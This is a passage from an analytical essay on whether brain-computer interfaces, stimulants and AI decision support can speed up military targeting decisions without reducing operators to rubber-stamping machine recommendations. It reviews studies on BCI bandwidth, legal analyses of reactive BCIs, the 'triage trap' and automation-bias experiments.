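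An incoming missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 39 metres in 130 milliseconds. Saving those milliseconds could decide whether a last-ditch gun fires in time, but it would shorten the pilot's forty-second check by only about a third of one per cent. Blankertz and colleagues add that the signals show an action being prepared, which a driver may still cancel, for example on seeing that it would be better to steer around the obstacle. Acting on the signal removes this last chance to cancel, so the faster action may not be the one the driver would have chosen.

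Braking needs only a single on-off signal. For anything more complicated, reading the brain is usually slower than using the hand. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, had 48 people without disabilities click on targets with a mouse and with a commercial headband. Participants achieved 5 to 6 bits per second with the mouse and about 0.4 with the headband, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

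This comparison is somewhat unfair to the headband, because the participants had trained with it for little more than an hour and had presumably used a mouse for years. The headband also relies mostly on signals from the muscles and eyes, so it barely counts as a brain interface. But the other non-invasive systems that Pino and colleagues cite are also much slower than the mouse. The best of them reached 0.82 bits a second in a test with six people.

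Implants do better. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite one that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of an expert typist. This is a huge improvement for someone who cannot move or speak, but a healthy pilot would need brain surgery to get an interface slower than typing. Blankertz and colleagues therefore doubt that direct control of computers by BCI is a realistic aim for healthy users.

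There are also reasons besides speed to want a BCI. Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) point out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a RAND Corporation study, that an operator who steers a drone by thought has both hands free for something else, such as a rifle.

### Finding targets in a stream of images

Reading the brain is more useful at the start of the process, when someone has to find a few targets among thousands of images. People can detect a target in under 150 milliseconds, according to *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces Based on Rapid Serial Visual Presentation*, but pressing a key takes longer. If images appear at ten a second and the analyst presses a key half a second after seeing a target, five more images have gone by. Because the delay varies, the software cannot reliably tell which image she meant. It can instead use an EEG cap to detect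 the P300, a brain wave that follows shortly after a person notices something significant, and match it to the right image.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program in 2008 to build this into a kit for soldiers, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. A 120-megapixel camera watched a wide stretch of ground, and software picked out anything that might be a threat, including swaying branches and passing birds. A person in an EEG cap then viewed these images at about ten a second. According to DARPA's own account, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person cut this to five an hour, and the system recognised 91% of the targets.

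MIT Technology Review reported the same drop as 35% to 0.2%, which matches DARPA's figures if both percentages are shares of the test's 2,304 events an hour. It also said the participant was reviewing recorded footage. DARPA did not give the number of participants and, more importantly, compared software alone with software plus a person, so the result doesn't show how much the EEG cap contributed. Someone looking at the same images and pressing a key might also have rejected most of the birds.

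Part of the benefit may come just from showing pictures quickly. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search accuracy* describes an experiment without brain reading, in which people searched for a target either in a whole image or in pieces of it shown one after another. The 33 people analysed found 63% of the targets in whole images and 70% in the rapid stream. The gain is small, but it requires only a change to the display.

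None of this shortens the later steps. *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* describes the usual arrangement, in which the system flags the images most likely to contain a target and the analyst then examines them. Suppose she views 600 images in a minute and the system flags twelve. If each takes forty seconds to check, she needs another eight minutes. The P300 can indicate that something caught her attention, but not whether the man in the picture is carrying a rifle or a spade.

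### Can augmentation speed up the thinking itself?

Understanding and weighing take up most of the pilot's forty seconds, and the evidence that augmentation can shorten these steps is weaker. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through the scalp to make some brain regions more active. According to Binnendijk and colleagues, the US Air Force became interested in it because its operators handle so many tasks at once. Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity*, tested 20 people at an Air Force base. Half received real stimulation and half received sham stimulation while they did several tasks at once on a computer. As the tasks came faster, the sham group's throughput levelled off at about 1.0 bits a second and the stimulated group's at about 1.3.

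A 30% gain would be valuable, but groups of ten are very small, and the wider literature gives little reason for confidence. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single tDCS sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Other researchers have disputed their method of combining the studies, so tDCS may still work in some cases, but no air force could count on a 30% gain.

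Stimulants mainly help tired people perform closer to normal. The US military has used caffeine for over a century, and the US Air Force has authorised modafinil for some long missions. In rested people, stimulants may slow decisions down. Franke and colleagues (2017) gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before fifteen-minute games against a computer. On all three drugs, the players thought for longer and lost more games on time. When those losses were excluded, they scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. In drift-diffusion terms, this looks more like requiring more evidence before deciding than accumulating evidence faster, which is good for deliberation but does little to make an operator quicker.

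Adaptive displays change what the operator sees or has to do when her workload gets too high. In a study by Wilson and Russell (2007), people supervised simulated drones while software estimated their workload from signals such as brain activity and gave them help when their workload rose. They performed better this way than with no help or with help at random moments. The second comparison suggests that good timing added to the benefit of the help itself.

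A display can also save time by offering fewer options. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts. Showing a pilot two targets instead of eight reduces the information in the choice from three bits to one, so by Hick's finding the part of the delay that depends on the number of options falls by about two thirds. But somebody has to decide which six targets to leave out, and if the software does this, the pilot saves time by no longer making those judgments.

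Training is the form of augmentation with the longest record. Klein's fire commanders could decide quickly because they had spent years doing the same kind of work. Making someone faster in general is much harder. Green, Pouget and Bavelier (2010) applied the drift-diffusion model to a task of judging motion and concluded that action video games make people faster at processing information and less cautious. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014) then ran two training experiments in which people played either an action game or a slower, puzzle-like game. One of the experiments also had a group that played nothing. All the groups improved by about the same amount on the perceptual task, probably because they had practised it. A military that wants its operators to judge target nominations faster should therefore train them on target nominations, including plenty of false ones.

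### Is there a ceiling?

Zheng and Meister argue that people have a speed limit that no interface will remove. They estimate that human behaviour conveys about ten bits of information a second, with similar figures for very different activities. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A competitor solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first has to memorise its position, which takes 65 bits to specify. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second.

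The eyes and other senses meanwhile take in around a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the fact that people can think about only one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, examine lines of play one by one, though they would gain a great deal from examining several at once. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with machines. Zheng and Meister predict that even through a Neuralink device, his brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

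Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Their table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, put the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what the conscious mind will deal with, at only 3 to 4 bits a second. But even an operator who could process 30 or 40 bits a second would still be far slower than a computer.

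Critics object to what the figure leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, which develops brain implants and has an interest in showing that people need high-capacity ones, puts the requirement for coordinating the joints at 465 bits a second. Both objections are fair for a pilot dodging a missile but matter much less for one judging a target. Sauerbrei found the argument for the figure "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

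Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that the body holds back. Jiang considers this an open empirical question but doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body and its rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands.

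He also separates three things that people call bandwidth: how many signals a device can record, how much information software can decode from them, and how much the user has selected and confirmed. More electrodes increase the amount recorded, but the amount confirmed may hardly rise because the user still has to decide.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain the pilot's delay. Approving or rejecting a target conveys at most one bit, which she could in principle deliver in a tenth of a second. She needs longer to take in the information behind the decision. Suppose the target file has 100 words, or roughly 500 bits by Zheng and Meister's method of counting. At the reading rates they give, she needs 11 to 18 seconds to read it. A BCI that transmits her answer doesn't reduce that time. A shorter file would, but she would then depend on the person or machine that decided what to leave out.

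### What militaries have and what they expect

People who forecast much larger gains usually assume technology that does not exist yet. RAND's study, for instance, included a one-day game in July 2018 in which scientists, engineers and current and former officers used imaginary BCIs in two urban battles. In one they had to clear a building, and in the other they had to respond to an ambush and evacuate a casualty, with drone swarms and autonomous weapons of the kind RAND expected around 2040. They could choose from six sets of tools, including decision support, direct control of machines and better training.

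The players used every tool at least a few times. They favoured decision support, direct control and physical enhancement, and rarely chose cognitive enhancement, though Binnendijk and colleagues think this may be because the battles were so short. Several players valued speed, including one who wanted a leader to know which soldiers were frightened or dead "without spending time to talk". In the building, however, many of the operators insisted that a human with a rifle should still do the shooting, because the task needed judgment and accountability.

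Binnendijk and colleagues also suggest that if combat outpaces human decisions, BCI may be the only way for people to keep up with machines. The game cannot support this claim, because the players assumed that the devices worked and nobody measured how long any decision took. It does show that people with relevant experience could think of uses for a working BCI. The RAND researchers warn against overstating the results of a single game, and the players pointed out that each tool's value would depend on its reliability in combat. An enemy might also jam the brain's very weak signals, leaving the operator slower than if she had never relied on the device.

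Stimulants and ordinary training are the only methods meant to speed up the operator's own brain that are in established military use. No military has publicly reported fielding a BCI or a brain stimulator for approving or controlling attacks. DARPA handed its threat-warning system to the Army's Night Vision Lab, a step towards use that falls short of issuing it to soldiers. The other methods have got as far as tests with volunteers or patients. Neuralink began implanting its device in paralysed people in 2024, and the main aim of such trials is to restore lost abilities.

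DARPA's more ambitious programs have mostly advanced the hardware. Neural Engineering System Design aimed for an implant that could read a million neurons and write to a hundred thousand, when existing implants had about a hundred channels. Paradromics was one of the companies it funded. By July 2019 a team led by Brown University had presented tiny implants that could transmit up to ten megabits a second. That maximum is a million times the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for the whole person, and it illustrates Jiang's point that recording more signals is different from getting more decisions.

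Another program, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, sought a portable device that could read from and write to the brain without surgery. Targeted Neuroplasticity Training aimed to help people learn skills faster, so any effect on decision speed would be indirect. In 2020 Binnendijk and colleagues judged that BCI applications were still in basic research and that most of the hardware was too large to use outside a laboratory. The 2026 studies by Pino and colleagues and by Jiang do not suggest that healthy operators will soon be able to act faster through a BCI than with their hands.

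The boldest forecasts concern skills that people would not have to learn. RAND's list of long-term possibilities, set roughly between 2030 and 2050, includes implanted sets of knowledge, though RAND did not claim to assess their technical maturity. One player imagined a BCI turning any combat medic into a surgeon. Jiang explains why physical skills are unlikely to transfer this way. A pianist's skill depends on her particular hands, on what she feels and hears as she plays, and on years of correcting mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not produce a second pianist. Likewise, a medic given a surgeon's brain patterns would probably still have to practise.

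## Does an accelerated operator deliberate or only ratify?

Suppose a future device let the pilot with five drones get through each forty-second check in twelve seconds. She could then answer every nomination on time, but so could a pilot who approved everything without looking. Whether augmentation preserves deliberation depends on what she does with those twelve seconds. Most writing on this is about brain-computer interfaces, and it is largely argument about devices that do not exist yet.

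### The case for connecting the brain

Enemark opposes BCIs for pilots, but he grants the main humanitarian argument for them. If a civilian walks into the target area after a drone has launched a missile, the pilot may have a few seconds to abort or divert it. She already has slightly more time than an operator on another continent, whose signals travel by satellite. A BCI could add a little more by detecting her decision before her hand moves. In air combat, it could also help her stop an attack on an airliner that the software has tagged as an enemy. It would probably save only a fraction of a second, which is sometimes enough to spare a life.

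In *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, Afina (2019) applies similar reasoning to defence. When an alert warns of incoming missiles and an AI suggests a response, the user has to decide in time whether to carry it out. Afina thinks a BCI with a built-in fail-safe could increase human control over such decisions, as long as the user can always override the machine. The BCI might also give users enough data to check a gut feeling before acting on it.

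BCIs might also help with assigning responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, it makes no sense to blame the machine, and it may be unfair to blame a commander who could not have foreseen the error. Ethicists call this a responsibility gap. *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command* (Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle, 2021) argues that neural links can close it by keeping an operator in the loop who applies "legal and ethical judgment" while the machines work at their own pace.

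The hardest argument to dismiss is RAND's suggestion that BCIs may become the only way for people to keep up with machines. If so, the alternatives to a pilot with a BCI would be no pilot or a slowed machine that loses the fight. A pilot who caught even one wrong tag in ten would be an improvement, and it would be odd to reject her for thinking less carefully than someone with an hour to spare.

But this argument depends on the operator catching problems, and its proponents leave open whether she would. The RAND researchers say a critical question is whether BCIs would allow meaningful decisions at such a tempo. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle also call for a collaborative "network command" and a framework of "cyborg ethics", so they do not expect the technology to secure human control by itself.

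Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people who deploy an off-the-loop weapon can keep clear lines of responsibility without live human input by setting its targeting parameters and operational limits in advance. If he is right, a military does not need BCIs to ensure that someone is answerable. His argument also implies that a commander could be answerable for a strike on a target that nobody had considered individually, so closing the responsibility gap would not guarantee deliberation.

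### Whose judgment is it?

Enemark's main objection is to BCIs that send information to the brain as well as reading from it. When a tag appears on a screen, the pilot can doubt it and look at something else. A two-way BCI would bypass her senses and deliver the drone's data straight to her brain. Enemark fears that she would come to feel "at one" with the AI she is there to supervise. She might experience "enemy aircraft" as something she had recognised herself, and although she could still stop the attack, doing so would no longer make sense to her.

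Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* compares this to autocorrect, which fixes typing errors but sometimes changes the meaning of a sentence before the writer notices. Soldiers might not know what an algorithm had inferred from their brain data or how it had adjusted their thinking in response. They could agree to use the device and still not understand its influence from moment to moment.

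Enemark also cites Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke (2023), who compare the future cyborg soldier to a minotaur, the mythical creature with a human body and a bull's head. They reverse Scharre's image of the centaur, in which human judgment directs the machine's speed and precision. In the minotaur, the AI directs the human, who carries out its instructions.

Nobody has shown that a BCI can affect people in the way Enemark fears. Experiments so far have sent the brain only simple signals. In one experiment described by RAND, a person with electrodes in the brain received navigation information from a simulated aircraft. Interpreting such a signal seems closer to reading an instrument than to having a thought that feels like one's own. The fear is more plausible for the devices that enthusiasts want, because users of an interface that feels effortless have fewer reminders that the information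 came from a machine.

If Enemark is right about those devices, slowing the machine or giving the pilot an hour to decide would not help, because she would have lost the independent viewpoint she needs to question her decision. A BCI that only reads commands would avoid the problem, and a second pilot looking at the raw radar picture might notice it. A minotaur does not need an implant, since a soldier who follows arrows on a headset without knowing why is already taking directions from software.

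Speed matters more to another of Enemark's worries, that people who cannot follow what is happening may feel they have no choice but to trust the AI. He calls such trust forced and therefore false. More time would help them, but reading their brains could make things worse. Britain's planned Tempest fighter reportedly includes sensors in the pilot's helmet, so that an AI could take over if she lost consciousness or became overwhelmed by stress. This is a sensible way to keep the aircraft flying if she faints. If the same arrangement covered target decisions, the AI would replace her when there were the most decisions to make.

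Enemark's other major objection concerns captured pilots and has little to do with deliberation. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to summon an armed drone, so her captors could treat her as a continuing threat and kill her, or remove the device by force. They might also suspect every other captured pilot of having an implant. A removable headset would avoid much of this danger, but headsets currently read brain activity less well than implants do.

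### Commands given before the operator is aware of them

The most detailed legal analysis of these weapons, *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025, *International Review of the Red Cross*), depends on whether the user is conscious of giving the command. Its example is a hypothetical soldier who controls an unmanned ground vehicle armed with a machine gun. With an active BCI, he looks around through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The computer recognises this brain activity and fires.

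With a reactive BCI, the operator watches a series of images, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the computer fires as soon as his brain responds to a target. That response comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, before he is aware of it. Koecke assumes that the response means he has judged the target lawful. This assumes more than existing systems can detect, since their signals show only that something caught the viewer's attention.

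Neither weapon can work without the soldier's brain, so Koecke treats the soldier as part of the weapon system as well as a combatant. The whole system, including the soldier, then falls under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. A user must be able to distinguish lawful targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.

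Koecke finds that the active BCI passes, because the soldier can hesitate and look around before he fires. In Sharkey's example of the man with the rifle, the soldier might notice the wolf. The reactive BCI could fire at the man before the soldier had a chance to notice it.

A defender of the reactive BCI could propose a test in which the soldier responds to simulated targets at full speed, then reviews them slowly and says which he would have attacked. If his fast responses nearly always matched his later judgments, he might not need to control each shot. But at five images a second he sees 300 a minute, so even 99% agreement would leave three mismatches a minute, some of which could be shots at people he would have spared.

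Koecke argues on legal grounds that testing cannot substitute for control. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and take all feasible precautions, and one feasible precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously. The military could answer that it needs the extra speed. Koecke replies that a ban would bind both sides, so neither would gain an advantage from speed, and that an army cannot choose faster weapons and then justify them by the pace they create.

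The first reply is weak against an enemy who ignores the ban or uses autonomous weapons that need no human brain. The second is stronger, but it applies only when the army, rather than the enemy, sets the pace.

Koecke's legal standard would put the soldier on the loop, supervising his own subconscious. He must understand how the BCI responds and be able to choose when to use it, supervise an attack, and abort it. Testing and training can meet the first two conditions. He cannot meet the requirement to supervise and abort because, although he can switch the device off at any time, he cannot stop a shot that his brain has triggered before he knows about it. Koecke concludes that the reactive BCI is unlawful in any situation. This is one scholar's argument about a hypothetical weapon, and no court has considered the question.

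Klein's fire commanders also relied on recognition, but they tested each plan mentally before acting on it, a step the reactive BCI leaves out. Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, asks for more than a mental test, because he thinks applying the law requires reasoning in language. Koecke replies that soldiers in combat don't talk themselves through the law either. Klein's research supports Koecke, since people can find a reason against a plan without putting it into words, provided they have the chance to act on that reason.

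Unlike Enemark's objection, this one would largely disappear if designers added a pause. The brain signal could flag an image and leave the soldier to decide consciously whether to fire, much as DARPA's threat-warning kit was meant to alert its users. Noll expects that a review thorough enough to satisfy the law would use up the time that such weapons save. That is probably true of the decision itself, but the soldier could still find his targets sooner.

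Designers could also use the reactive signal to stop a weapon from firing instead of to fire it. Researchers have already used brain signals to correct robots' mistakes, according to RAND. If a soldier's brain registers an error before he is aware of it, the signal could delay the shot while he takes another look. The army would usually lose one target to a false alarm, whereas a false command to fire could kill a civilian. In missile defence, though, a false alarm could get the crew killed.

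A soldier can pass Koecke's test without deliberating, because he can imagine pressing a button as thoughtlessly as he can press one. With an active BCI on the C-RAM gun, the operator would still have the same few moments to certify a target.

### Options that nobody sees

An operator with plenty of time, no implant and full conscious control may still have very little to deliberate about. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI has highlighted a single building while the aircraft overhead run low on fuel. The software has evaluated other buildings and other readings of the evidence, but the commander does not see them. She can only approve or reject the building she is shown.

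Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this triage trap from automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives the machine's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the alternatives never reach her. Training her to be more sceptical helps with automation bias but does much less for the triage trap, because she doesn't know what is missing.

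Talbert's example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was searching a hotel's surveillance footage for a man. He slipped out of a side exit with his head down, in a simple disguise. The software did not recognise him, so it ranked that camera's footage below others with more confident matches. When another sensor later suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and identified him by his uneven walk. Someone who looked only at the top-ranked cameras would have missed him however long they looked. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof that the pattern is common.

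The problem is older than AI. Commanders can't watch everything themselves, so they have always relied on staff to choose what to show them. But a commander can ask a staff officer what she left out, and two officers may leave out different things. A single program that ranks every feed will tend to make the same omission everywhere, and an enemy who learns what it overlooks can exploit that.

A BCI would not fix this if it only sent the pilot the same selection faster. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that is slower. Judging independently would then take more time, because a pilot who receives two other explanations for a radar track has to read them before she can weigh them.

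### When a score replaces a judgment

Machines can also narrow a decision by changing how they present it to a person. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that proportionality, the legal test for excessive civilian harm, requires a commander's own legal and ethical reasoning, and that decision-support systems encourage commanders to treat it as a calculation. Casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices turn parts of the judgment into numbers.

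Suppose the software predicts three civilian deaths from each of two strikes. One strike would kill an artillery observer who is directing fire onto a crowded town, and the other would kill a supply clerk on his way home. A commander could reasonably approve the first and refuse the second. The software could add a score for military value, but someone would still have to decide how many civilian deaths a given score could justify, which the law does not specify.

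Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a longer trend towards quantification. An earlier example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a US policy that set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. A commander could easily start to treat anything below the cutoff as acceptable, even though the cutoff did not determine what was legal. Dorsey expects AI to strengthen this habit because it produces such numbers quickly and for many more targets.

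Numbers can also protect civilians. Without an estimate, a commander might assume that a building is empty because she wants to strike it. A cutoff also creates a pause, since a senior officer has to re-examine any strike above it. Dorsey accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help prevent legal violations, but her note focuses on the risks and does not measure how often commanders defer to a score.

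Whether a commander deliberates depends on both how much time she has and how the question is put to her. With more time, she could ask what the estimate omits, such as people who might fall ill later because the strike cuts off their water. But an extra ten minutes will not change much if she thinks her job is to check that three is less than the cutoff.

### Working harder and thinking worse

Drugs could also impair an operator's deliberation, even though they don't hide alternatives or put a machine's conclusion in the brain. Enemark mentions the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale's concern that some performance-enhancing drugs could leave soldiers dissociated and not fully aware of what they are doing. A more ordinary risk is that an operator stays alert and works hard but makes poorer choices.

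Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this with 40 healthy volunteers. Each took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions, without knowing which was which. They then solved knapsack problems on a computer, where the aim is to pack the most valuable combination of items without exceeding a weight limit.

Taking the most valuable item first often fails. Suppose the weight limit is 10 kg, and the items are one of 6 kg worth 10 points and two of 5 kg worth 8 points each. Taking the 6 kg item leaves no room for either of the others and scores 10, while leaving it out makes room for both and scores 16. A good solver has to question an attractive first choice, just as a pilot has to question a machine's top-ranked target.

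On the drugs, people spent longer on the problems and tried more moves. They found the best solution in roughly half of cases, about as often as on the placebo, but the average value of their knapsacks fell. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the drugs increased effort but reduced its quality, apparently because people searched more randomly. Participants who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

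The chess players mentioned earlier did better on two of the drugs when they did not run out of time, so the effect probably depends on the task. Knapsack problems have a correct answer and involve no machine advice, and the volunteers were not exhausted, so the trial doesn't show that a pilot in the tenth hour of a mission would decide better without modafinil. The trial measured effort but not how engaged people felt. But a supervisor watching these volunteers would have seen them working harder and could easily have concluded that they were thinking more carefully.

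### How to tell whether someone is ratifying

A better way to find out whether operators deliberate is to vary what they see and record how they respond. In a simulator, an air force could show a pilot the same "hostile" tag twice, once on an aircraft diving towards a ship and once on an aircraft climbing along a civilian air route. If her answer never changes, the evidence isn't affecting it. The trainers could also change the tag and keep the evidence the same, though she might reasonably give some weight to a tag from accurate software. This test covers only evidence she can see, so a pilot in the triage trap could pass it. Pilots may also be more careful in a simulator than on the fourth night of a campaign.

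An operator's reasons can also help show whether she deliberated. Talbert would require whoever authorises a strike to explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. To help detect ratification, the sentence should include something the recommendation did not, such as "it has left the air route and isn't answering the radio". Talbert would also have analysts record an initial judgment before they see the software's confidence score, which makes them less likely to base their own confidence on it.

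But people can produce reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most of the time they did not notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Conversely, Klein's firefighters made skilled decisions but denied having made any. Talbert himself warns that people under pressure may turn such safeguards into a ritual.

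Trainers can also plant errors among the nominations and count how many the operator catches. Someone who catches one error in four has only about a 6% chance of missing ten in a row, so even a short test can expose an operator who is barely checking. The trainers also need to count how many correct nominations she rejects, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error. The main weakness is that trainers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and operators may learn to spot those but still miss a new kind. To test for the triage trap, trainers would have to plant something that the software leaves out and see whether anyone looks for it.

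Finally, they can check whether she takes longer over harder cases. In the drift-diffusion example from the previous section, halving the strength of the evidence raises the average decision time from 0.76 to 0.92 seconds. An operator who approves everything has no reason to slow down when the evidence is weak. But a strict deadline can make response times similar for easy and hard cases even when someone is trying to deliberate, and an expert may recognise quickly what a novice finds difficult. Confusion, distraction or a stimulant can also lengthen response times, as a stimulant did for the volunteers who took longer to pack their knapsacks and ended up with less valuable ones.

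## What do experiments show about checking machine advice under time pressure?

Psychologists have been planting errors in machine advice since the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had people fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who used it missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission). They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and fully accurate instruments (errors of commission). People without the computer did better at monitoring.

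Mary Cummings (2004) applied this research to time-critical software, including military systems. She argued that people who accept a computer's answer tend to stop looking for evidence against it, especially when time is short. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, draw on her work to warn that time pressure may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

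People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is more reliable than their own judgment. Writers on military AI often cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias and the USS Vincennes in 1988 as an example of algorithm aversion. An experiment on speed should measure both kinds of error. If a deadline makes people follow more advice of every kind, they will accept more bad advice but reject less good advice, and the overall effect will depend on how good the advice is.

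### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

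Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

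The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because switching is often right. Someone who ignored all advice would have a switching rate of zero but would also reject every good recommendation. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Another of the study's results is better evidence that knowledge helped. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's corrections, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

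The experiment can't isolate the effect of speed, because the harder rounds combined less time with more heavily obscured pictures. Participants who had AI advice switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds, but we don't know how much of this came from having three fewer seconds. The time limit also applied to the first identification, before any advice appeared. The pilot with five drones, by contrast, gets the machine's conclusion first and has to hurry when she checks it.

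### Were cadets better at resisting bad advice?

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For this comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted automation bias whenever someone changed an answer to match wrong AI advice. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

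Kahn and colleagues also give a second pair of figures, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These are about twice as high because they cover only trials with wrong advice, while the first pair covers all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The second pair is also adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. If half the advice was wrong, the unadjusted figures would be 7.8% for cadets (20 errors in 258 trials) and 18.0% for civilians (143 in 796), close to the adjusted ones. The second pair is the better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

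Even the second pair doesn't take into account whether the participant's first answer was right. There are four possible situations:

| First answer | AI advice | If the participant keeps the answer | If the participant changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agrees with good advice | Abandons a right answer that the AI supported |
| Right | Wrong | Resists bad advice | Automation bias |
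| Wrong | Right | Rejects good advice | Uses good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agrees with bad advice | Corrects the error despite the AI |

Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, so civilians probably had fewer right answers that wrong advice could change. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have given up a right answer in about 10% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians in about 35%. This estimate is rough, partly because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the published figures understate the gap between cadets and civilians.

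A more serious problem is that the study's figures for algorithm aversion appear to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice. They report aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

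The number of trials suggests that many cadets counted as averse to the AI's advice already agreed with it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, we would expect about 524 trials. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they can't have left out the many trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If the advice was right in about 258 trials, the 229 cases of "aversion" would be nearly nine in ten of them. Cadets who got three quarters of the practice aircraft right are unlikely to have disagreed with a correct AI that often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But if most of these cadets already agreed with the AI, the 44–45% figures are very weak evidence of aversion.

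### Deferring without a deadline

People can defer to a machine even when they have as much time as they want. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran two simulations of drone warfare for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each trial, participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had shown. The picture stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted to think.

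A robot then agreed or disagreed with participants at random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their answer 65% of the time with a plain machine that showed its answer as text and 68% with an animated humanoid.

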